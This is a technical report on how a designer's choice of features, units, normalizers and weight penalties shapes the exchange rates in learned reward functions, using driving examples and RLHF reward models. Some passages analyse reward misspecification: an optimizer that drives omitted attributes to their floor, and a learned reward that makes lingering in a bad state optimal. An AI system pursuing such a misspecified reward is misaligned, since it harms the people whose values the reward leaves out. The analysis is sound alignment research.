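# Feature scaling and normalization as value judgments in learned reward functions

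## How a reward function is learned and what its designer supplies

In reinforcement learning, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a state, an action, a trajectory or a text, and training pushes a system toward behavior that increases the number. Engineers sometimes write the rule by hand, but often they learn it from what people do or which of two outcomes people prefer, because few people can state how much comfort they would trade for how much time. Some parts of a learned reward function still come from its designer rather than from data. Before learning starts, the designer chooses the input quantities and their units, rescales them to comparable sizes (normalization), and may cap them or transform them nonlinearly.

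*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes driving as a multiattribute problem. The quality of a drive depends on progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Someone has to identify these attributes, measure each one and combine the measurements into one number for a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that makes up the drive. Learning can do much of the combining, but identifying and measuring the attributes is mostly left to the designer.

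### The linear reward and its exchange rates

The simplest way to combine several quantities is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·f₁ + … + wₙ·fₙ

Each f is a feature, a measured quantity that enters the reward. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies the feature, and is usually learned from the data. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of r over its time steps.

Imagine a car on a highway that can follow one of two trajectories over the next few seconds. Trajectory A has an average speed of 25 m/s and an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt) of 1 m/s³. Trajectory B has an average speed of 28 m/s and an average jerk of 2 m/s³. With illustrative weights of 0.2 per m/s of speed and −0.5 per m/s³ of jerk, A scores 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 and B scores 5.6 − 1.0 = 4.6, so the reward function ranks B slightly higher.

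The margin comes from the exchange rate, which is how much of one feature offsets one more unit of another. Here it is −0.5 / 0.2 = −2.5, which is negative because jerk lowers the reward. The car has to gain 2.5 m/s of speed to make up for one more m/s³ of jerk, and B offers 3 m/s.

Real reward functions seldom use raw measurements. A measurement xᵢ first passes through a fixed function gᵢ, its response curve, so that fᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ). To find the exchange rate, make a small change in two measurements and require that the reward stay the same: wᵢ·gᵢ′(xᵢ)·dxᵢ + wⱼ·gⱼ′(xⱼ)·dxⱼ = 0. The rate between j and i is then

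wⱼ·gⱼ′(xⱼ) / (wᵢ·gᵢ′(xᵢ)),

the amount of xᵢ that one more unit of xⱼ is worth. The weights in this expression come from data. The slopes g′ come from the designer.

Dividing by a constant is the mildest case. If g(x) = x/M, the slope is 1/M everywhere. If the designer divides speed by 40 m/s and jerk by 10 m/s³, the same car has weights of 8 and −5, and the rate is still (−5/10) / (8/40) = −2.5. Speed now has the larger weight, where jerk had it before, but the car's choices have not changed, so a reader cannot judge a feature's importance from its weight without knowing the divisor.

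A curve can also restrict which tradeoffs the reward function can represent. If speed enters through its natural logarithm with a weight of 5 and jerk is left raw, the exchange rate is still −2.5 at 25 m/s but −1.0 at 10 m/s, because the slope of the logarithm is 1/x. Every setting of the two weights now makes the rate proportional to speed, so the reward function cannot represent a driver who wants the same compensation for a jolt at all speeds, whatever the data. A tradeoff is expressible if some setting of the learnable parameters can produce its exchange rate.

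Economists use the same ratio in models of consumer choice, where they divide one coefficient by the coefficient on cost and call the result willingness to pay. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of this ratio is undefined, because the true cost coefficient might lie arbitrarily close to zero. The car's ratio has the same weakness. If the weight on speed were 0.02 instead of 0.2, it would take 25 m/s of speed to offset one unit of jerk. The ratio is unreliable when the data provide little information about the weight in the denominator.

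### Weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, but the problem has no unique answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that setting all weights to zero makes any behavior optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behavior. Demonstrations are also imperfect, so there may be no sensible reward that makes all of them optimal.

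Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by modeling the demonstrator as a noisy chooser. Among all probability distributions over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations, they took the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference that the match does not require. It has the form

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) is the total reward of trajectory ζ and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a better one is exponentially more likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm maximizes the probability of the demonstrations. At each step it compares the demonstrated features with the features that the current weights predict, and moves the weights to shrink the gap.

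If A and B are the car's only options, the illustrative weights give B a probability of about 52.5%. Suppose a driver took B on 70% of such occasions. B has 3 more units of speed and 1 more of jerk, so the weights fit this rate exactly if 3·w_speed + w_jerk = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Speed and jerk weights of 0.5 and −0.65 satisfy this, but so do 0.2 and 0.25, which mean that the driver prefers more jerk. Data on choices between trajectories that mix speed and jerk differently would distinguish these two pairs. Without such data, choosing between them requires another criterion, typically a penalty on large weights (regularization), which is equivalent to a prior belief that weights are small.

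With richer data, the method recovers a good deal. Ziebart and colleagues had more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 counts covering road type, speed category, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The learned model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. They also expressed the learned costs of turns and road types in seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour, so the costs can be compared as amounts of time. The researchers assumed that drivers were weighing time against safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of the 22 counts measures stress.

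The speed-and-jerk example takes its features from *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Huang, Wu and Lv fitted a linear reward to individual drivers on a Los Angeles highway, using 35 five-second trajectories from each. Summing over every possible trajectory to get Z is impractical, so they summed over a few dozen candidates that they generated themselves by varying the target speed and lane. Across 100 drivers, the personalized rewards predicted the car's final position with an average error of 2.07 meters, compared with 4.50 meters for a pair of standard car-following and lane-changing models. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the learned rewards, because it counts the closest of their three most probable trajectories while the standard models produced only one, but the weights still carry information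 about the drivers.

The linear form remains in use, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) works with the same equations. The form is mathematically convenient because the fitting problem is convex when the reward is linear in its parameters, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum. But linearity is an assumption, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the maximum-entropy method while replacing the weighted sum with a distance between a state's features and the learned parameters.

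### Weights from comparisons

Some behavior is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In that case the designer can show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The standard statistical model for the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding a constant to every score does not change it. The zero point of a reward learned this way is therefore arbitrary. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature."

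This is the maximum-entropy formula with two trajectories in place of all of them, and the car's illustrative weights again give B a probability of 52.5%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this resemblance. It treats demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as noisy choices from a set of options, with better options exponentially more likely. In a comparison the person sees both options, but for a demonstration the designer has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

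A single comparison yields at most one bit of information, which is a strong reason to keep the reward simple. In *APReL*, a software library for learning robot rewards from comparisons, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) assume a linear reward over known features, written Φ, and explain that "since Φ is given, we only have to learn the weights." In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) write that features are typically hand-coded and that this can lead to inaccurate models. In a driving scenario, they had a neural network learn one additional feature from the comparisons, and predictions of people's choices improved.

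Another option is to drop the weights. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) criticizes linear rewards as not expressive enough and instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model built on a kernel. The kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, which determines how much a judgment about one applies to the other. The designer no longer has to assume that reward rises or falls in a straight line, but does have to supply the kernel.

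### Neural reward models

A neural reward model learns its own features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a network on their preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

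Reward models for language models also end in a weighted sum. In the usual design, which both *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describe, the prompt and answer go into a pretrained language model, and a linear layer turns the internal vector at the last token into one score. But training can shape the vector as well as the weights, and the vector's entries have no units, so a person can't interpret the ratio of two weights. The score still implies exchange rates between qualities such as length and politeness. To find them, one has to edit answers and see how the score changes.

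The designer still makes choices when a reward function is learned. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the zero point. They tuned a penalty on the network's weights to keep its error on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training error, and they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score of such a model as an absolute utility. The warning matters most when engineers add the score to other scores, or rescale it within a group of answers to the same prompt, as the training method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does.

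### What is fixed before the data arrive

For a reward with named features, the designer's choices fall roughly into the order in which a measurement travels toward the final number.

| Choice | What it decides | In the highway model of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which quantities can affect the reward at all | Speed, longitudinal and lateral acceleration, jerk, risk to the front and rear, collision, braking forced on other cars |
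| Units | What "one more" of a quantity amounts to | Meters and seconds |
| Normalizer | The divisor that sets a feature's size | The feature's largest value in the dataset |
| Response curve or kernel | How worth changes along a feature, or how far a judgment carries over to similar cases | Speed enters unchanged; risk falls exponentially with the time gap between cars |
| Clipping | The limit beyond which differences stop counting | No cap on speed or jerk |
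| Penalty on weights | Which weights win when several fit about equally well | 0.01 times the sum of squared weights |

The order of these steps can vary. Huang and colleagues apply the exponential at every time step, add up the results, and only then divide by the maximum. They learned seven of the eight weights from data and fixed the collision weight at −10, because the model was more accurate with that weight fixed than learned. They picked the strength of the penalty from three candidates by how well the resulting rewards fitted drivers' behavior. The researchers chose the structure containing the learned weights partly by convention and partly by testing what predicted best.

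This report examines the thesis that choices of this kind can be value judgments, meaning that their justification rests partly on what is worth wanting and not on facts alone. "Value" here has its moral sense. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that reinforcement learning also uses the word for a numerical estimate of future reward, and that papers on human feedback do not always distinguish the two. If the thesis is right, a divisor or a cap can favor some people's tradeoffs over others', or rule some tradeoffs out, before anyone has expressed a preference.

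## Features: what the learned objective can take into account

If a reward function omits a quantity z, such as the water a car throws over people at the roadside, changing z leaves every score the same, so the exchange rate between z and any feature is zero. Demonstrations in which drivers take great care over z cannot change this, because they affect only the weights, and no weight multiplies z. For instance, the highway model of Huang and colleagues has no feature for engine noise, so noise has an exchange rate of zero.

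This holds when everything else stays fixed. In real data it seldom does, and a feature that varies with z can pick up z's influence. Say a person's reward is w_x·x + w_z·z, and in every recorded situation z changes by a units whenever x changes by one. A learner that has only x will give it a weight of w_x + a·w_z. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The learner still predicts well as long as x and z keep moving together.

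### A worked example: slowing down for cyclists

In a hypothetical example, drivers on wet streets choose between 12 m/s and 8 m/s. Their own reward is 0.2 per m/s of speed and −2 for splashing a cyclist, which happens only at 12 m/s with a cyclist alongside. They choose noisily, following the maximum-entropy formula. On an empty street, the higher speed gives them 0.8 more reward, so they choose it 69% of the time. Beside a cyclist, it gives them 1.2 less, so they choose it 23% of the time.

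The designer supplies one feature, speed. The learned weight now depends on where someone happened to record the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations beside a cyclist | Learned weight on speed | Predicted share choosing 12 m/s, on any street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 69% |
| A quarter | 0.08 | 58% |
| Half | −0.04 | 46% |
| All | −0.30 | 23% |

In the last two rows the drivers appear to dislike speed, although they all like it. With the half-and-half data, the learned reward favors driving too slowly on empty streets and too fast beside cyclists, and more data of the same mix only makes the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. Splashing itself still doesn't affect the reward, so if the car can go through a puddle beside a cyclist or around it at the same speed, the two paths get equal scores.

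Adding a feature for splashing solves the problem if the demonstrations include streets with and without cyclists. The weights then have to satisfy 4w = 0.8 and 4w + s = −1.2, which recovers the drivers' own weights of 0.2 for speed and −2 for splashing. If every demonstration includes a cyclist, only the second equation applies, and it can't determine the two weights separately. A penalty on squared weights would then give about −0.28 for speed and −0.07 for splashing, which is nearly the same mistake as before.

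The drivers slow down to keep cyclists dry, but the fitted reward function rewards slowing down for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this kind of error can happen even when no feature is missing, since the reward function in the paper can assign any number to any state. People who compare two short stretches of behavior may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard formula assumes that they count only the reward earned along the way. If people judge single steps like this, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward of a state is the future reward that people expect from it, plus a constant.

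In a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent must pass through a slightly unpleasant state (reward −1) to reach a very good one, and then spend a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If a learned reward gives the unpleasant state some credit for leading to the good one, it can make staying in the unpleasant state forever optimal, which is the worst possible outcome. The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to return to and the state before it is easy to stay in.

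### Optimizing a reward that leaves something out

The harm from omitting a feature also depends on how far the system optimizes its reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only J of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but uses more of a limited resource, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's reward is continuous and rises with each of the J attributes, and the robot keeps increasing its reward toward the maximum it can reach.

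Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little, spend the freed resource on an included one and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final.

That may be tolerable if the floors are high. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Suppose that for every utility level u, the achievable states at least as good as u form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then optimizing any incomplete reward of this kind eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness this outcome is not guaranteed. For example, if utility and resource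 use are both plain sums of the attributes, a robot could trade one attribute for another forever without lowering utility, though diminishing returns typically make such trades harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, added together, the optimum puts those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total utility of 14.1. As the system optimizes this reward, utility can rise before it falls, so early results may look encouraging.

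The theorem covers every increasing reward over the J attributes, so learning better weights for them does not avoid its conclusion. But its assumptions are strong. A planner that picks from a few dozen humanlike trajectories never gets near the limit. An omitted attribute declines only if it competes with an included one for a scarce resource. And a learned reward need not increase with every attribute that people value, as the negative weight on speed shows.

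The paper also analyzes two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that gains in its reward can be real gains, but this requires it to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising which attributes the reward includes, choosing those that currently matter most per unit of resource. This provably helps if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a compatible view from the economics of contracts, which routinely fail to cover every contingency, and treats misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely the result of poor engineering.

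### Detecting behavior that fits no feature

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look in a person's behavior for signs that the list of features is missing one. They multiply the reward in the maximum-entropy model of noisy choice by a factor β, which measures how reliably the person picks better trajectories. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, keeping the weight vector at length one so that values of β are comparable. If β is near zero for every candidate set of weights, the person's behavior looks random under all of them, probably because they care about something the features do not measure.

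In the first test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were trying to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When they were trying to keep the cup away from their bodies, which no feature measured, confidence (β) was low for every set of weights, as it should be.

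The researchers then repeated the test with the person in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too. The method inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop, which is the cyclist problem on a real robot. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence again, because other participants took paths that ignored the laptop. The method therefore depends on demonstrations varied enough to separate the missing feature from its stand-in.

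People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. Bobu and colleagues estimated β from the effort of these corrections, by comparing each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who turns a cup upright may also lower it slightly, but turning a cup is a very inefficient way to lower it. In recordings from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

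A third group of 12 participants corrected the robot by pushing it while it was learning. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the reward included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The robot either learned fully from every push or learned less from pushes that its features explained poorly. When the feature was missing, the second method came significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second method, but they did not rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The second method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing when a feature is missing, but it does not teach the robot that feature.

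A low β can also mean that the noisy-choice model is wrong, and the method cannot distinguish between the two causes. The method becomes less effective as the reward function gets more flexible, because a flexible function can usually fit a single demonstration.

### Features whose importance depends on context

A reward function can include the right feature and still give it the wrong influence. A kitchen robot with a fixed weight on distance from the stove gives up as much time to avoid a cold stove as a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's preference for safety over efficiency is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance matters for safety. They replace each feature φᵢ(s) with a calibrated feature φᵢ′(φᵢ(s), s), a small neural network that takes in the original feature and the whole state s. When the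 stove is off, the calibrated distance feature should return the same number two steps from the stove as it does ten steps away. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

Ordinary comparisons cannot cleanly separate a feature's weight from its calibration, because the exchange rate depends on the weight multiplied by the slope of the calibrated feature. A larger weight with a gentler slope fits just as well. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore use two kinds of question. In the first, a person sees two states and judges in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, with "equally" as a permitted answer. In the second, the person says which state they prefer overall. Someone who cares mostly about speed and someone who cares mostly about safety could give the same answers to the first kind and different answers to the second.

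The researchers tested this with simulated people in three tabletop tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared calibrated features with networks that learned a shared representation from overall preferences alone. When context affected one feature, calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15% with only 5 to 10 preference questions, and matched the networks with a tenth as many questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features. The simulated people's rewards were themselves weighted sums of calibrated features, which favors the method.

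In a study, 12 real participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their own preferences than the uncalibrated ones, with little further gain between 50 and 100 questions. They disagreed about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six shared a general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. A designer who wrote one such rule into a feature would have overruled about half of this small group.

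Calibration makes omissions somewhat less severe, because an omitted quantity can still serve as context for the features that are included. If the state records puddles and cyclists, a calibrated speed feature could give speed more weight near them. But someone still has to supply the original features and decide what the state records. In the simulations, the learned features also sometimes continued to vary with distance when the stove was off and distance was irrelevant.

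### The objection from neural reward models

A neural reward model has no list of features, so it avoids some of these problems, though not all. A large network can represent far more tradeoffs than a weighted sum of eight measurements, and training can produce features that no designer thought of.

The network still cannot respond to information absent from its input. When a reward model scores text, the user's age, or whether they later regretted taking the advice, can affect the score only through traces in the text, which serve as stand-ins for those facts. The network also starts with the features of the pretrained language model it is built on, so choosing that model means choosing the reward model's initial features.

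*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives a first indication that the choice of base model matters. The study used ten open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained reward models on both bases, and the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "love" while the Llama version favored "freedom." Across all ten models, however, the statistical evidence for an effect of the base model was weak. Models with similar positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, ranked the tokens similarly (coefficient 0.69), and the base model added little beyond that (0.05, p < 0.10).

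A more systematic follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), put 54 versions of the question to ten such models and used a dictionary from psychology to sort the answers into agency words, such as "success" and "skills," and communion words, such as "love" and "friends." When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The same split appeared in the base models' word probabilities, before any reward-model training.

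These ten models differ in more than their base. Three of the four built on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none of those built on Llama has more than 8 billion. The stronger evidence comes from two reward models that the researchers trained with identical preference data and settings, one from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a Gemma model with 2 billion. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

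In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. The source of the comparisons mattered little. For these two, then, the base model acts more like a prior belief than a missing feature. It favors some tradeoffs when data are scarce, but enough data can override it.

Other gaps persisted. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, favored communion words even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases, but Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

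The experiments show that two developers with the same preference data and training settings can end up with reward models that rank love and freedom differently because they started from different base models. The experiments cover only one-word answers and, in the controlled runs, a single contrast between two kinds of value. They do not show how large the effect is in ordinary conversation or which parts of the network produce it.

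## Scale: when changing a feature's units changes the learned reward

A designer who has chosen speed and jerk as features still has to decide how to scale them. Speed can enter the reward in meters per second, in kilometers per hour, or as a fraction of its largest value. In the simplest kind of fit, this choice makes no difference.

Suppose the designer multiplies each feature fᵢ by a positive constant dᵢ. Dividing each weight by the same constant gives

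(w₁/d₁)·(d₁f₁) + … + (wₙ/dₙ)·(dₙfₙ) = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ,

so every reward function that was available before the change is still available, and no new ones appear. The maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry formulas depend on the weights only through the reward. If some weights maximized the probability of the data before the change, those weights divided by the dᵢ maximize it afterward, with the same predictions and the same exchange rates between physical quantities. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) relies on a more general version, in which the weights absorb any invertible linear transformation of the features.

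This argument assumes that the learner selects weights only by how well the resulting reward fits the data. In many learners, the selection also depends on the size of the weights, which changes with the units. Below, vᵢ is the weight the learner stores for the rescaled feature, and wᵢ = dᵢ·vᵢ is the raw weight, measured per original unit.

### Penalties on large weights

The most common penalty, the L2 or ridge penalty, adds λ·Σvᵢ² to the quantity that the learner minimizes. In terms of raw weights, this is λ·Σ(wᵢ/dᵢ)². A feature with large numbers needs only a small stored weight to have a given influence, so its penalty is low. *Adaptive penalization in high-dimensional regression and classification with external covariates* (2018) concludes that, without standardization, a penalized fit favors features on a larger scale. Standardizing a feature means dividing it by its standard deviation,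 usually after subtracting its mean. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes this as the convention before ridge regression.

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two trajectories and 90% of the time takes the one that is 3 m/s faster and 1 m/s³ smoother. As in the earlier driver example, the choices determine only one combination of the two weights: 3·w_speed − w_jerk = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Under a very weak L2 penalty, the learner picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared stored weights.

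| Units of the features | Raw weight on speed (per m/s) | Raw weight on jerk (per m/s³) | Speed that offsets 1 m/s³ of jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s and m/s³ | 0.66 | −0.22 | 0.33 m/s |
| km/h and m/s³ | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.03 m/s |
| m/s and ft/s³ | 0.33 | −1.20 | 3.6 m/s |

All three reward functions predict this driver's choices equally well, but their exchange rates differ by up to a factor of 140. The rate is proportional to the square of d_jerk/d_speed. A stronger penalty would shrink both weights without changing the rate.

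With more varied data the effect is milder. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the estimates for linear regression with uncorrelated features. If the data contain no noise, ridge regression keeps the fraction

n·ν / (n·ν + λ/d²)

of a feature's true coefficient, where n is the number of observations and ν is the feature's variance in its original units. Since n and d² enter this fraction in the same way, dividing a feature by 10 shrinks its coefficient as much as discarding 99% of the observations would.

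The formula also shrinks the coefficients of rare features more, because their variance is lower. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in a share q of cases has variance q(1 − q). With 1,000 observations and λ = 10, a feature that is "yes" half the time keeps 96% of its coefficient, while one that is "yes" 1% of the time keeps about 50%. With standardizing, both features keep the same fraction, but the estimate for the rare feature becomes noisier.

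Larsson and Wallin also fitted real datasets with the lasso, which penalizes absolute values instead of squares. In one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardization all got coefficients of zero when they instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value. In another, the choice of scaling hardly affected prediction error. That result is less reassuring when the goal is to learn exchange rates between features rather than to predict, because rewards that predict equally well can imply very different exchange rates.

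Under an L2 penalty, duplicating a feature has the same effect as multiplying it by √2. The learner can split the feature's weight w equally between the two copies, which lowers the penalty from w² to 2·(w/2)² = w²/2. Partial duplicates have a weaker version of this effect. The highway model of Huang and colleagues includes longitudinal acceleration, lateral acceleration and jerk, so to the extent that these rise and fall together, the penalty for putting weight on ride roughness is lower than it would be with only one such feature. Exact duplicates don't change the lasso penalty, because two halves of w have the same total absolute value as w.

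### Gradient descent that stops early

Even without a penalty, the fitting algorithm can favor some features. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, often zero, and repeatedly moves each stored weight in the direction that reduces the error L, at a rate of −∂L/∂vᵢ. Because wᵢ = dᵢ·vᵢ, this rate equals −dᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ, and the raw weight changes dᵢ times as fast, at −dᵢ²·∂L/∂wᵢ. Changing speed from m/s to km/h therefore makes its raw weight change about 13 times as fast.

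*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows how closely early stopping resembles a penalty. With very small steps and uncorrelated features, after time t a coefficient has covered the fraction 1 − exp(−t·s) of the distance from zero to its final value, where s is the variance of the feature after any scaling. If training stops when the coefficient of an unscaled feature has covered 63% of that distance, the coefficient of a feature with the same original variance that the designer divided by 10 has covered only 1%. The paper also proves that the expected squared error of the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t.

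Running the algorithm to convergence removes the effect if the data determine the weights uniquely. If they don't, gradient descent from zero on a least-squares problem converges to the solution whose stored weights have the smallest L2 norm, the same solution that a very weak L2 penalty selects.

Changing the scale of features can also stop learning. *Incremental Gauss-Newton Descent for Machine Learning* (2024) reports an experiment that rescaled the features in FrozenLake, a small grid game, without changing the task. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates future reward, had worked with the original features at a learning rate of 1. After the rescaling, it learned nothing during the experiment, and lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁸ only partly compensated.

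### Limits on the size of the weights

Some methods impose a hard limit on the weights, such as a maximum length of 1 for the weight vector. This limit alone excludes no exchange rate between features, because any weight vector can be shrunk to fit without changing the ratios between its weights. It excludes some exchange rates when the method also requires the reward to separate good trajectories from bad ones by a fixed amount.

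*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a recent method of this kind. In one version, the learner looks for weights that score each preferred trajectory above its alternative by at least a set margin, and whose absolute values add up to no more than a set bound. If the margin and bound are both 1, and speed is in m/s and jerk in m/s³, the constraints for the driver in the table allow every exchange rate at which jerk is unwelcome. If the designer measures jerk in units of 10 m/s³ instead, the constraints allow one m/s³ of jerk to offset at most 0.22 m/s of speed. No allowed weights then represent someone who cares more about jerk than that, even though the driver's choices are the same.

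Units can also determine where a search for reward weights begins and how finely it resolves them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure that turns a task description into a linear reward. Its example features include trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars, and the procedure has no step that puts features on a common scale. Each weight can initially be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each question to the user cuts the remaining region of possible weights through its center. With only these two features, the first question is effectively whether saving a second is worth a dollar, or $3,600 an hour. If duration were in hours, the question would be whether saving an hour is worth a dollar.

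A bad starting point does little harm, because each answer removes a large share of the remaining weights. The stopping rule is a bigger problem because it uses a fixed error tolerance. For someone who values time at $20 an hour, the weight on seconds is 0.0056 times the weight on dollars. With a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure could stop before distinguishing this person from someone who does not care about time. Shi and Knox remove redundant features before fitting, which also limits the duplication effect.

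### The prior over exchange rates

When the fit error is the negative log-probability of the data, using an L2 penalty amounts to assuming that each stored weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). This assumption is about the stored weights, so its meaning depends on the features' units. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, give the example of predicting votes from age, where a prior that suits age in years would be wrong for age in months.

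For a reward function, this assumption implies a prior over exchange rates. Suppose speed has a range of 30 m/s and jerk a range of 6 m/s³, and the designer divides each feature by its range. The two stored weights then have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger in absolute value, which makes the median absolute ratio between them 1. At that ratio, a full range of jerk trades for a full range of speed, so 1 m/s³ of jerk trades for 30/6 = 5 m/s of speed.

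The prior is broad. The ratio of two such weights follows a Cauchy distribution, which puts half the probability on absolute exchange rates between about 2 and 12 m/s and a quarter above 12. It also gives even odds that speed and jerk have weights of the same sign, so a person who likes speed is as likely to enjoy being jolted as to dislike it. But the prior's median still sets a specific exchange rate between jerk and speed, which depends on how the features are scaled. With raw features in m/s and m/s³ the median would be 1 m/s, and with speed in km/h it would be 0.28 m/s. A designer who divides by ranges just to help the optimizer still assumes that crossing the full range of jerk matters about as much as crossing the full range of speed. If the ranges come from a dataset, that assumption depends on which dataset is used.

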